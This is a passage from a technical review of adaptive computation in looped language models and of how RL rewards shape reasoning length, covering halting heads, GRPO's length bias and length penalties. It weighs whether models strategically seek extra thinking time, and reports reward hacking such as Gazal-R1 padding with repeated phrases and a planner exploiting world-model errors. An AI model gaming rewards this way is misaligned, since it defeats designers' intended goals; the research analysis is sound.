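A larger entropy weight isn't always safer. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, trained Ouro-style models with 160 million parameters, at first with a constant weight of 0.1. The first step did all the language modelling, and the other three passed its output on almost unchanged. Training without the entropy term for the first 500 million tokens didn't help, since the model collapsed as soon as the term was added. Increasing the weight very slowly worked, from 0 to 0.01 over the first 5 billion tokens and then to 0.05 at 20 billion.

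This looks like the collapse that Marchenko and colleagues found, but the cause seems to be different. A strong entropy term forces the head to spread its probability over all the steps, so every step has to predict well, including the first. An easy way to achieve this is to compute the prediction in the first step and leave it unchanged in the rest. A head that spread its probability evenly would still run all four steps under a 90% exit rule, even though the last three did nothing. Forced exits would show that the predictions were no better at step four than at step one, although the model would appear to be taking extra time to think.

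The two teams also used different model sizes, warm-ups and ways of passing the state between steps, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. In *CHASE*, Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) added Ouro's gate to looped Mamba models, which use a different kind of layer. They found that too small an entropy weight could collapse the exit distribution and too large a weight constrained it too much. They chose 0.25, well above the weight that was too strong for Mishra and colleagues. There is no reason to expect one value to suit every model, because b matters only relative to the differences in error between steps.

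Yu and colleagues started from a model they had already trained to run four steps and gave the gate a starting bias of −2. They aimed for an average exit at about step 3.2 and an entropy of about 1.0 (the maximum for four steps is 1.39). With the bias alone, the gate would start at an average of about 3.3 and an entropy of 0.97. Reaching the target is therefore good evidence that the gate hasn't collapsed, but poor evidence that it has learned which tokens need more steps.

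### The same depth for every token

A halting head can avoid both extremes and still hardly distinguish between inputs. Mishra and colleagues examined the released Ouro models and found that most tokens exited at step two or step three, depending on the threshold. Practically none exited at step one, and most exited at the same step as the previous token. In the versions trained for reasoning, with a threshold of 30%, essentially all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated tokens exited at step two.

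Mishra and colleagues blame the entropy term, which applies to each token separately and pulls every token towards the same even spread. With an even spread, the running total would be 25% after step one and 50% after step two, so a threshold of 30% would stop every token at step two. No threshold above 25% would allow an exit at step one. Ouro's second training stage adjusts the gate afterwards, but the released models still behave much like this.

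They fix this by applying the prior to the average distribution over a whole batch of tokens. For example, suppose a batch has one easy token, which gains nothing from a second step, and one hard token, which gains a lot. If the easy token always stops at step one and the hard token always continues, the average is split evenly between stopping and continuing. The new term doesn't penalize this, whereas the original does because each token's own distribution has no spread.

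In the small models, the change made the exit step vary much more from token to token. With an even prior, the exit step differed by two or more between neighbouring tokens 13.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the original method. With two priors that favoured earlier exits, the new method's figure was about 20% for both, compared with 0.2% and 2.5% for the original. In a sample of text, the new model often stopped after one step on words such as "Department", "part" and "result", where the next token was "of" or a comma. It ran all four steps after most commas, where the next word is harder to guess. Mishra and colleagues judged how well the depths matched difficulty by reading a few samples, and they haven't tested the method on large models.

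Ouro's gate is not fully degenerate, because its remaining variation is useful. On six maths, science and coding benchmarks, the larger reasoning model averaged 48.9% when it ran two steps on every token. When Mishra and colleagues used the gate to set the number of steps, with a threshold of 30%, the model averaged 2.3 steps and scored 58.5%. It scored 62.1% when it ran four steps on every token.

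### The head also decides which steps get trained

If a halting head performs badly, the problem could be the head or the internal states it reads. Popescu and colleagues designed experiments to separate these two causes. They trained small looped models, with up to six steps, on arithmetic expressions modulo 23. They knew how hard each expression was from its number of operations, which went up to ten.

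Some of the models learned a halting head together with the rest of the network, as is usual. These heads were either linear, like Ouro's gate, or small two-layer networks. The other models trained without a head, using a loss that gave each step a fixed weight. The weights were either the same for all six steps or a geometric series that put 30% on the first step and less on most later ones. After training, these models stopped once their best answer was far enough ahead of the second best.

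Popescu and colleagues then measured how many steps each model needed on average to reach a given accuracy, over three training runs.

| Training | Stopping signal | Average steps for 95% accuracy | Average steps for 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed geometric weights | lead of the best answer | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Linear head, geometric prior | head | 2.80 | not reached |
| Two-layer head, geometric prior | head | 3.58 | not reached |
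| Fixed equal weights | lead of the best answer | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Linear head, even prior | head | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Two-layer head, even prior | head | 4.30 | not reached |

The models with heads needed about twice as many steps or more, even though Popescu and colleagues chose the best entropy weight for each kind of head. The heads still responded to difficulty, since they gave harder expressions more probability at later steps. But forced exits showed that these models' early answers were often worse, especially on hard expressions. In one comparison, a model trained with a head got 76% right even after all six steps, while a model trained with fixed weights got 100%.

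The most informative test was to freeze a trained network and fit a new head to its internal states. The new head could learn when to stop, but it couldn't change the states or the answers. New heads came close to full accuracy with far fewer steps on networks trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the original head on networks trained together with one. The same kinds of head were used in both cases, so most of the fault lies in the states that joint training produced.

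Popescu and colleagues also trained new heads on a target based on the gain from one more step, as in Ouro's second stage. These heads tended to exit later than heads trained with PonderNet's loss, but they didn't balance accuracy and compute any better. This fits the earlier calculation that Ouro's target gives only a weak signal to stop.

It is less certain how far the diagnosis extends to large language models. On a version of the odd-or-even task, the models all reached about 99% accuracy, using an average of 1.3 steps with fixed equal weights, 1.8 with a linear head and 2.4 with a two-layer head. Popescu and colleagues could not retrain Ouro, so they could change only its stopping rule. Simple rules based on confidence, or on how much the state was still changing, used fewer steps than Ouro's gate in seven of twelve comparisons and were more accurate in five. They did both in only three,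 so the gate is reasonably good for the states it has.

The arithmetic results also complicate using forced exits to test for wasted steps. If joint training makes a model's early answers worse, the later steps do improve them, and running long is the right choice for that model. The waste shows up only in comparison with a model trained differently.

### Is drift to the last step "buying thinking time"?

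A model that drifts to the last step runs for as long as its designers allow, just as it would if it had set out to get more compute. But the two-step derivation produces this drift from two error values and one adjustable probability, none of which represents the exit rule. Gradient descent doesn't need such a representation to produce the drift, as with the trick in Graves's footnote, so the drift is weak evidence for strategic manipulation.

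It isn't clearly reward hacking either, because running long is the right policy when later steps predict better and the loss doesn't penalize them. The eight-step experiment comes closer to reward hacking because the extra steps achieved almost nothing, but the designers' entropy bonus rewarded spreading probability over them.

The collapses to the first step are also evidence against a general tendency to seek compute. The same kind of head, trained with much the same loss, lost nearly all its extra steps when the learning rate started too high. If there were a general tendency to acquire more thinking time, skipping the learning-rate warm-up should not remove it.

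Reinforcement learning also pushed one head toward stopping earlier, although one might expect it to encourage longer computation. Marchenko and colleagues trained a larger looped model on maths problems, with a reward for correct answers. When this training could change the exit probabilities, the average probability of exiting at the last step fell from 0.29 to about 0.03 over 140 updates. They explain that such training makes the words in bad answers less likely. The later steps gave those words higher probability, so shifting exit probability to the earlier steps also made the words less likely. In a second run, which prevented training from using this shift, the average probability of exiting at the last step stayed between 0.28 and 0.31.

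Over the same period, the first run's written answers grew from about 500 tokens to 6,500 at update 120, when three quarters of them hit the length limit. This growth doesn't show that the model was replacing hidden steps with written ones, because the answers had already reached about 3,000 tokens before most of the collapse. The average reward then fell from 0.69 to 0.23, so the extra text wasn't improving the answers.

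## Does a halting head control the compute that is actually spent?

Even a well-trained halting head only outputs probabilities. The number of steps that run also depends on the exit rule, the other tokens in the batch and the software around the model. A model can run nearly all of its available steps while its head predicts that it needs fewer than half. Where researchers have measured this gap, ordinary features of training and serving explain most of it, though it might look as if the model is taking extra time.

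### Predicted, spent and paid steps

Wu and colleagues at Apple trained looped models from scratch in four sizes, from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with a limit of eight steps. They report the steps that the head predicts and the exit rule spends, as well as "paid steps", the number a whole batch runs until its slowest token finishes.

They compared two losses. The mixture loss resembles Graves's design. It averages the internal states from all eight steps, weighted by the head's probabilities, and scores only the prediction made from that average. The per-step loss is PonderNet's, which scores a separate prediction at every step. Both include a geometric prior with an average of about three steps.

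| Model size | Loss | Exit threshold | Predicted steps | Spent steps | Paid steps, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | mixture | 90% | 3.81 | 7.86 | – |
| 370M | mixture | 90% | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| 770M | mixture | 90% | 3.63 | 7.67 | – |
| 1.3B | mixture | 90% | 3.61 | 7.61 | – |
| 140M | per-step | 30% | 4.33 | 3.11 | 4.71 |
| 370M | per-step | 30% | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |
| 770M | per-step | 30% | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 |

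The mixture models ran about twice as many steps as their heads predicted because, under a 90% rule, a token runs all eight steps whenever more than 10% of its probability is on the last one. The per-step models ran fewer steps than predicted because a 30% rule stops most tokens before the predicted average.

The prior doesn't account for all the late stopping. A head that matched it exactly would reach 90% at step six, so training must have moved extra probability to the last step. It's hard to see this as an attempt to get more compute, because these networks ran all eight steps on every token during training, whatever the head output. Shifting probability to the last step only changed how much each state counted in the loss.

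Lowering the threshold makes the mixture models stop earlier, but their predictions get much worse. Wu and colleagues measure prediction error in bits per byte of text. At a threshold of 50%, the 370M model ran about three steps and its error rose from 1.081 to 1.276. A model of the same size with no halting head, trained with varying numbers of steps, had an error of 1.108 at three steps. At every size, this simpler model did better once the exit rule saved more than about one step in eight.

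### A loss that never scores the stopping point

The mixture loss never scores the single state at which a token stops. To test whether this was the problem, Wu and colleagues ran all eight steps but made the prediction from the last state alone. The mixture models' error rose by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte, most of the 0.24 gap between their smallest and largest models. The per-step models' error did not rise.

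The fault is in the states that the mixture loss produces, not in the averaging used to read them. A mixture model that exits early reads a shortened average of the states so far instead of a single state, but when Wu and colleagues read the per-step models through the same kind of average, those models did almost as well.

Scoring every step didn't by itself keep the number of steps low. With a weight of 0.01 on the prior, the 370M per-step model still ran more than six steps, even under a rule that stopped each token once its cumulative halting probability reached 5%. This is the feedback described in the last section, where the steps that already have the most probability get the most training. In one 140M model, the predicted average number of steps rose from about 3.0 to 5.55 over the first 9,000 updates.

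A weight of 0.1 made the early steps usable. The per-step models then ran about three steps and beat the model without a head by about 0.02 bits per byte at the same number of steps. Some of that advantage arose because the model without a head had rarely trained on runs as short as three steps. When Wu and colleagues retrained the 140M model without a head on more short runs, the advantage fell from 0.020 to 0.006. Raising the weight to 1.0 produced degenerate halting, with nearly the same shallow depth for every token.

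### Waiting for the slowest token

Servers usually generate many sequences at once, so the wait for the slowest token matters in practice. With 32 sequences, the 370M per-step model's tokens stopped after an average of 2.8 steps, but the batch ran for an average of 4.4. The model generated text about 1.6 times as fast as it would have with all eight steps. If every token had stopped after 2.8 steps, it would have been about 2.3 times as fast.

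Most of the head's advantage disappears in this setting. If the model without a head gets the 4.4 steps that the batch actually runs, the per-step model's lead shrinks from 0.022 bits per byte to 0.001. For the 770M model it shrinks from 0.025 to 0.003.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro. At a threshold of 50%, which barely affects its predictions, tokens averaged 3.55 of the four steps, a saving of about 11%. A batch of 32 tokens ran 3.96 steps, a saving of 1%. When the model processed 2,048 prompt tokens together, it ran at least 3.98 steps at every threshold they tried, because some token nearly always needed all four.

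A log that records only steps per batch would therefore make an easy token appear to use as much compute as the hardest token in its batch. Wu and colleagues describe a scheduling method by Schwethelm and colleagues that can fix this by giving a stopped token's place to a token from another sequence. The exit rule still stops each token at the same step, but the computer no longer waits for the hardest token to finish.

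Generating one sequence at a time also avoids the wait, but it leaves gaps in the information needed for later tokens. At each step, the model looks up stored information, called keys and values, from earlier tokens, and a token that stopped at step two has none for steps three to eight. When these entries were missing, the per-step models did worse than the model without a head. Reusing the entries from the token's last step restored almost all of their lead with no measurable loss of speed. Even then, the per-step models didn't beat models trained to run about three steps on every token.

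### The same head under different rules

In Ouro's released code, the head doesn't save any compute. Pagadala found that the code runs all four steps for every token, then uses the head's probabilities to choose which step's output to read. The evaluation code for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model had the same problem. Because the threshold doesn't affect running time in such code, an observer who lowered it and saw no change in running time might wrongly conclude that the model was resisting an earlier stop.

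Pagadala estimated how much compute the halting head would save from stored four-step runs of the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, with one halting decision per multiple-choice question. As a check, he actually stopped the model early on 600 development questions, and the exit steps and answers matched the estimates in every case.

The main comparison was between Ouro's own head and the added probe described earlier. Pagadala fixed the analysis in advance and ran it once on a sealed test set of 8,517 questions. Of these, 4,750 came from OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, which he had also used in development.

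He chose the thresholds on development questions, in two ways. The loose rule allowed an estimated loss of up to one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all four steps. The strict rule also required the upper end of the statistical margin of error to be within one point. These are the savings on the test set:

| Rule for choosing thresholds | Probe | Ouro's head | Probe minus head |
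|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 33.7% | 35.9% | −2.2 points |
| Strict | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 points |

The same head saved about a third of the steps at one threshold and less than a fifth at another, so it is risky to draw conclusions about a model from its savings at a single threshold. Neither rule for choosing the threshold gives a clear winner. Five of the six thresholds chosen by the loose rule lost more than one point of accuracy on the test set, which exceeded the rule's limit. Under the strict rule, the probe saved more steps but also lost more accuracy, 0.39 points on average against 0.08. Most of its extra savings came from CommonsenseQA.

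A much simpler method, which needs no training, stops when the probabilities of the possible answers barely change from one step to the next. It saved 23.8% under the strict rule, compared with the probe's 23.9%. Pagadala doesn't treat this as proof that the two methods are equally good, but the result gives little reason to train a probe.

The probe also failed on Social IQa, a benchmark of questions about social situations that he hadn't used in development. It stopped at step two on 1,785 of 1,930 questions, and accuracy fell from 43.3% to 40.1%. Ouro's head lost no accuracy there but saved only 2.8% of the steps, so someone judging the two by compute alone would have wrongly concluded that Ouro's head was the faulty one.

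### Does the gate follow difficulty?

A head that saves little compute could still give its steps to the right tokens. Wu and colleagues tested this in the 140M per-step model by shuffling the exit rule's step counts among the tokens. The error rose by 0.008 bits per byte, about two-fifths of the model's original lead. The head therefore distinguishes between tokens, though most of the lead came from the early steps being better trained.

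Ouro's gate tells them apart much better. With a very low threshold of 5%, it ran an average of 2.4 steps, and its predictions were 0.30 bits per byte better than they would have been with the same average number of steps assigned regardless of difficulty. For tokens that ran more than one step, the last step reduced the error by 1.1 to 1.7 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while one more step would have reduced it by less than 0.05 nats. This is close to the result of applying the value-of-computation formula.

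The heads that Wu and colleagues themselves trained were worse at directing steps to the tokens that benefit from them. The number of steps correlated more strongly with how hard a token was to predict (0.48 to 0.56) than with how much the extra steps helped (0.21 to 0.23). The hardest fifth of tokens got the most steps, but the middle fifth benefited most. Some tokens are hard to predict because the text could continue in many ways, and more computation can't settle which. A head that responds to difficulty can waste steps on these tokens.

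Natural text makes this difficult to study because nobody knows how much computation each token really needs. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) used artificial tasks with controllable difficulty, such as modular arithmetic. The models learned to run more steps on harder inputs without being given difficulty labels. But when the inputs were larger than any in training, the models ran more steps and still failed. PonderNet, by contrast, ran extra steps on longer odd-or-even problems and answered almost all of them correctly. Running more steps on harder inputs is good evidence against degenerate halting, but it doesn't show that the extra steps are useful.

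Moosa and colleagues also compared a version that set each token's depth before the loop began with one that decided after every step whether to continue. On a synthetic language, the early decisions correlated more strongly with three measures of complexity (0.62 to 0.67) than the step-by-step decisions did (0.46 to 0.49). On the algorithmic tasks, however, the step-by-step version needed fewer steps for the same performance, so a head that tracks visible difficulty more closely isn't necessarily more efficient. They conclude that early decisions rely on fixed features of the input, while later ones follow the progress of the calculation.

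Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether the output of Ouro's gate can be used to decide which whole questions get more steps. The test ran a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro with additional reinforcement learning on 50 logic questions. Kirin averaged the gate's output over each prompt, used it to assign depths to the questions, and compared the results with 100 random assignments of the same mix of depths. The gate-based assignment beat the 95th percentile of the random results at only one of 19 average depths, scoring 88% against 86.1%. That is a difference of about one question, and one such success in 19 comparisons is roughly what chance would produce.

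This test had little power to detect good choices because steps after the second made little difference. The model solved 38% of the questions with one step, 84% with two, 86% with three and 80% with four. The result also doesn't contradict the 0.30 advantage, because Wu and colleagues assigned depths to tokens and Kirin assigned them to questions. An easy question can contain a few hard tokens, and averaging the gate over the prompt hides them.

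### Stopping after the answer has settled

Other evidence suggests that Ouro's gate fires much too late. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues examined eight looped models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). For each token in a generated answer, they found the first step after which the model's top choice never changed. In the Ouro models and two others, 76% to 89% of tokens had settled at the first step. Ouro's gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 steps after the token had settled.

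These figures exaggerate the delay in normal use. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six steps, although it was trained with four. With a limit of four, the gate can't be more than three steps late. They also identified the settling point by looking back from the last step, but at step one the later outputs that would show whether the top choice stays the same don't exist yet.

In the same models, 73% to 88% of the total change in the output probabilities came in later steps, after the top choice had settled, and the gap between the top two tokens kept growing. Ouro's training loss falls as the probability of the correct token rises, even if that token is already the top choice. A gate fitted to improvements in that loss may well continue after the top choice has settled.

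The minority of tokens that change after the first step can also determine whether a solution is correct. If they make up 11% to 24% of tokens, a 500-token solution contains 55 to 120 of them, and one wrong digit can make the final answer wrong. This may be why Ouro's larger reasoning model did much better with four steps than with two in the benchmark tests described earlier, even though most tokens settle early.

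However, extra steps can do harm. When Olszowiec and colleagues tested how well each step predicted the next token of a maths prompt, the 1.4-billion-parameter base model was most accurate, at 60.5%, around its trained depth. After six steps, its accuracy had fallen to 58.0%. The versions trained for reasoning usually predicted the prompt best at step one or two. This test measures how well the models predict the prompt, not whether they solve the problem, so the results don't conflict with the benchmark gains.

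### Refinement past the peak

The clearest case of harmful extra computation comes from planning and doesn't involve a trained halting head. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that use a world model, a network that predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions. The planner samples many action sequences, scores each by roughly how far from the goal it is predicted to end, keeps the best, and samples new ones around them. A simple rule stops the refinement when the average score of the best plans has almost stopped improving.

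On a simulated task called Wall, the planner succeeded 57.6% of the time after 11 rounds of refinement, but only 35.6% of the time after the maximum of 30. The predicted cost kept falling, so the stopping rule let the planner run for 29 rounds on average, with a success rate of 36.4%.

| Planner on the Wall task | Average rounds | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the best fixed depth | 11 | 57.6% |
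| Stopped when the cost stalls | 29.04 | 36.4% |
| Always run to the maximum | 30 | 35.6% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that further refinement exploited errors in the world model. The search found plans that the world model scored higher but that worked worse in the simulated world. This partly resembles reward hacking, since the planner improved a measured score at the expense of the real goal. But the long runs were a side effect of the misleading score. Nothing in the system had learned to prolong the search, because the world model was frozen and the researchers wrote the stopping rule by hand.

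The same kind of rule works well when extra refinement neither helps nor hurts. On PushT, a task about pushing an object, it cut the average from 30 rounds to 26.4 without changing the 85.2% success rate. With a different planner, on 19 control tasks, it kept 98.9% of the best fixed-depth performance while using an average of 3.8 rounds.

Adjusting the rule can't fully solve the problem on tasks like Wall. Zhang and colleagues construct two idealized cases in which the predicted cost falls in the same way but the best stopping points differ. A fixed rule that uses only the predicted cost must stop at the same round in both cases, so it stops at the wrong round in at least one. Improving the score can help. On Wall, averaging five predictions for each plan raised success at 30 rounds from 35.6% to 50.8%, although each round then required more computation.

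## Do language models stretch or hide their written reasoning when its length is rewarded or priced?

Unlike the planner on the Wall task, a reasoning model can learn to prolong its thinking. Reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to well-rewarded answers more likely, and this changes the probability of the end-of-thinking token along with all the others.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models with a reward of 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer after 3,000 tokens therefore gets the same reward as one after 300. Extra tokens carry no penalty up to the length limit, like the steps in the zero-price column of the earlier example.

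Some evidence suggests that this kind of training particularly affects when a model stops reasoning. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) cites studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning when told to go straight to the answer, while models trained only to imitate examples followed the instruction. But the habit can begin before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, already wrote phrases like "wait" and "let's check" before any such training. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but the responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

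### A bias towards long wrong answers

Training can also favour length by accident. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the tokens in an answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO weights each token by the advantage divided by the answer's length.

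Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If one wrong answer is 500 tokens long and the other is 5,000, the weights are as follows.

| Wrong answer | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | −0.002 | −0.0001 |
| 5,000 tokens | −0.0002 | −0.0001 |

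The last column uses Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' correction, which drops the division by the standard deviation and divides every answer by the same constant, here 5,000. Only the ratio between the rows matters, since the learning rate can make up for a difference in scale. Under GRPO, each token in the long answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the short answer gets. The short answer's tokens include the one that ended it, so training discourages that early stop ten times as strongly as any single choice to continue in the long answer.

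For right answers, the bias favours short ones instead. If the two right answers in this group were also 500 and 5,000 tokens long, the effects on length would cancel. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers generally do balance in GRPO, so the bias is not very significant there, and that it matters more in a later variant called GSPO. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) instead expects responses to lengthen on hard training sets until the model can solve most of the questions. A group with no right answers has no effect either way, because every reward equals the average. The push towards length would be clearest in training on wrong answers alone, which *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes encourages longer outputs.

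Liu and colleagues tested the correction by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO and with the corrected method, Dr. GRPO. At first, responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only the GRPO responses kept growing after the gains in reward slowed. On test problems, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing the model's accuracy. So some of the growth was probably useful, and some came from GRPO's division by length.

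This is close to the with-and-without comparison that would establish reward hacking, but the bias toward long answers came from the formula that turned rewards into updates, not from the reward itself. Liu and colleagues also found the same faulty division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't contain it. When responses grow longer during training with this code, that is weak evidence that the model learned to seek thinking time, or even to reason better.

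### What longer thinking buys

Researchers can measure the value of extra thinking by overriding the model's decision to stop, as they do with forced exits in a looped model. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Thinking More always Help?* with three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Whenever a model generated the end-of-thinking token, they replaced it with the word "Wait" and let the model continue.

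In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking length increased from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. The other models and sets of maths problems showed the same rise and fall. Even with no penalty for length, the best of these three stopping points is the middle one, whereas in the earlier four-step example it was best to stop at the last step when there was no penalty.

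Ghosal and colleagues suggest that longer thinking spreads the model's answers more widely, and that this accounts for the rise as well as the fall. They illustrate it with two bell curves, one for the model's answers and one for the reward. Suppose the centres are 2 apart, the reward curve has a variance of 1 and the answers have a variance of v. The average reward is then proportional to

(1 / √(1 + v)) × exp(−2 / (1 + v))

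This is 0.14 when v is 0, 0.30 when v is 3, and 0.22 when v is 15. A little spread lets a model that is usually wrong hit the right answer more often, but a lot of spread scatters its answers too widely. In one of the models, the spread of sampled answers did increase as it was forced to continue. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that some of the early continuations corrected mistakes.

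They also found that, with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, taking a majority vote over several independent attempts gave up to 22% higher accuracy than a single extended attempt. These models would therefore have little reason to scheme for a very long run.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer to such questions is always two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer, so the effect depends a good deal on the task.

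Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways and sometimes got conflicting results. They either requested a particular reasoning budget in the prompt or sampled five responses to each question and sorted them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest, but it did not drop this way when the prompt set the budget. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 did better with larger budgets, but its longer sampled responses were less accurate than its shorter ones.

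The most likely reason is that questions that are hard for the model lead to both longer responses and more errors. For the same reason, a log of ordinary use would make long thinking look more harmful than it is. The requested budgets are better evidence, though they controlled the actual length only loosely.

These results all date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the length at which accuracy starts to fall may well be different now.

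### Putting a price on length

If free tokens lead to long responses, the obvious remedy is to charge for them. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the usual form of a length penalty:

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

This penalty applies only to right answers. With γ at 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens lower the expected reward by 0.09 if the model has a 90% chance of being right, but by only 0.002 if it has a 2% chance. The penalty therefore does little to discourage long reasoning on questions the model will nearly always get wrong. The halting head of the Tiny Recursive Model had a similar weakness, since it also allowed the longest runs on problems the model couldn't solve.

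Peng and colleagues compared several ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and AIME25 is a set of much harder competition problems.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME25 accuracy | AIME25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Reward for correctness only | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Plain length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
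| Peng and colleagues' method | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The plain penalty shortened GSM8K responses by 75% and left the model less accurate than before training. Peng and colleagues attribute this kind of failure partly to a fixed penalty being too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. That explanation doesn't fit these results very well, because the penalty hurt accuracy most on the easier benchmark.

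GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be a better explanation. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, with lengths of 400, 400, 500 and 500 tokens. With γ at 0.0001, the rewards are 0.96, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.95. The standard deviation is only 0.005, so the advantages are +1 for the shorter answers and −1 for the longer ones. A difference of 100 tokens counts for as much as the difference between right and wrong did in the earlier group. Easy questions produce many groups like this, so training on them could push the model to keep shortening its answers until it starts making mistakes.

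Their own method compares lengths only among correct answers, limits the size of the length term, and weakens it on questions the model often gets wrong. Compared with training on correctness alone, it used far fewer tokens and kept nearly all the accuracy.

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, report a similar result with a 32-billion-parameter medical model. A penalty on overlong responses cut the average length from about 1,428 tokens to 245, and the average later recovered to 465. Some of the short responses were badly written and seemed to contain invented material. In both cases, penalizing length made the models stop too early. Any tendency they had to prolong their thinking was too weak to overcome a fairly crude penalty.

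### Paying for a target length

A designer may want a response to fit a budget rather than to be as short as possible. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, reward closeness to a target of B tokens:

length reward = max(1 − γ × ((B − length) / B)², 0)

Here γ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for longer ones. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the length reward is 0.44 for a response of 1,000 tokens, 1 at 4,000, 0.75 at 4,500, and zero at 5,000.

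This reward encourages padding. The length term has a weight of 0.15, so a model that could finish in 1,000 tokens gets about 0.08 more reward by stretching its response to 4,000, whether or not the answer is right. A correct answer adds 0.70, so padding raises the total reward only if it doesn't reduce accuracy much. Wen and colleagues tried to discourage padding in an earlier stage of training, where nearly all the example responses finished below the budget. But they also count fuller use of the budget as an advantage of their method, so a model that filled it would partly be doing what they wanted.

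The software inserts eight markers into the text to show the model how much of its budget remains. After training with progressively tighter budgets, the model finished within a 2,000-token budget on 86.8% of a set of maths problems, and within a 10,000-token budget on 98.6%. The larger budget raised accuracy only slightly, from 83.6% to 85.2%.

This model had good information about when its time would run out, which strategic manipulation would require. Training rewarded it for finishing on time, and it mostly did, which shows that models can learn to plan around a limit when trained to.

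### Padding for reward

Gazal-R1 is the clearest case of a model stretching its reasoning. After the harsh length penalty, Adly and colleagues tried a reward that fell with length for right answers and rose with length for wrong ones, hoping the model would explore further when it was stuck. But the reward for a wrong answer rose with length whatever the extra text contained, and the model began to repeat phrases.

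Repeating text to make a response longer is reward hacking, because the designers wanted more reasoning but rewarded length. If some wrong responses happen to contain repetition and score higher because they are longer, training will make repetition more common. Adly and colleagues don't report how often the repetition occurred, so the size of the effect is unknown.

They responded by penalizing repeated three-word sequences. A response that contains "let me check" twenty times has far fewer distinct sequences than total sequences, so it loses reward. The penalty is much less useful against filler that keeps using new words. Later in training, the model went through an unstable period in which it wrote meaningless phrases and put asterisks around nearly every word, but it recovered.

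Rewards for visible reasoning don't always have this result. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to write 50 reward functions and trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each. The best one scored thinking by its number of lines, giving 1 point for one line, 2 for two, and 3 for three or more, and separately rewarded correct answers and proper formatting.

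Ahmadi and colleagues then checked for padding on 1,319 GSM8K problems. The trained model's responses averaged 6.13 lines, with 6.47 for correct responses and 5.51 for incorrect ones. The correct responses also contained more arithmetic. The researchers conclude that the evidence doesn't support the simplest kind of padding, in which the model adds empty lines to collect the reward.

That conclusion is reasonable but quite narrow, since it covers one small model and only padding that would not have raised its reward. The reward function ignores blank lines, and the reward stops rising at three lines, so the model had no reason to add empty lines or write a fourth. Very easy problems would be a better test, because one line is enough to solve them and the model might split it into three. Comparing the number of lines with and without the line-counting reward would also help.

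The rewards probably explain the difference between the two cases more than the models do. Gazal-R1's reward for wrong answers kept rising with length, while Ahmadi and colleagues' reward soon reached its maximum.

### When the answer grows instead

All of this assumes that the extra text appears in the part of the output whose length is counted. A reasoning model writes both thinking and an answer, and a reward can affect the two differently.

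Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, trained models on maths, science and open-ended requests such as writing tasks. Open-ended requests have no correct answer to check, so another language model scored the responses. During training, the answers to these requests grew rapidly while the amount of thinking stayed about the same.

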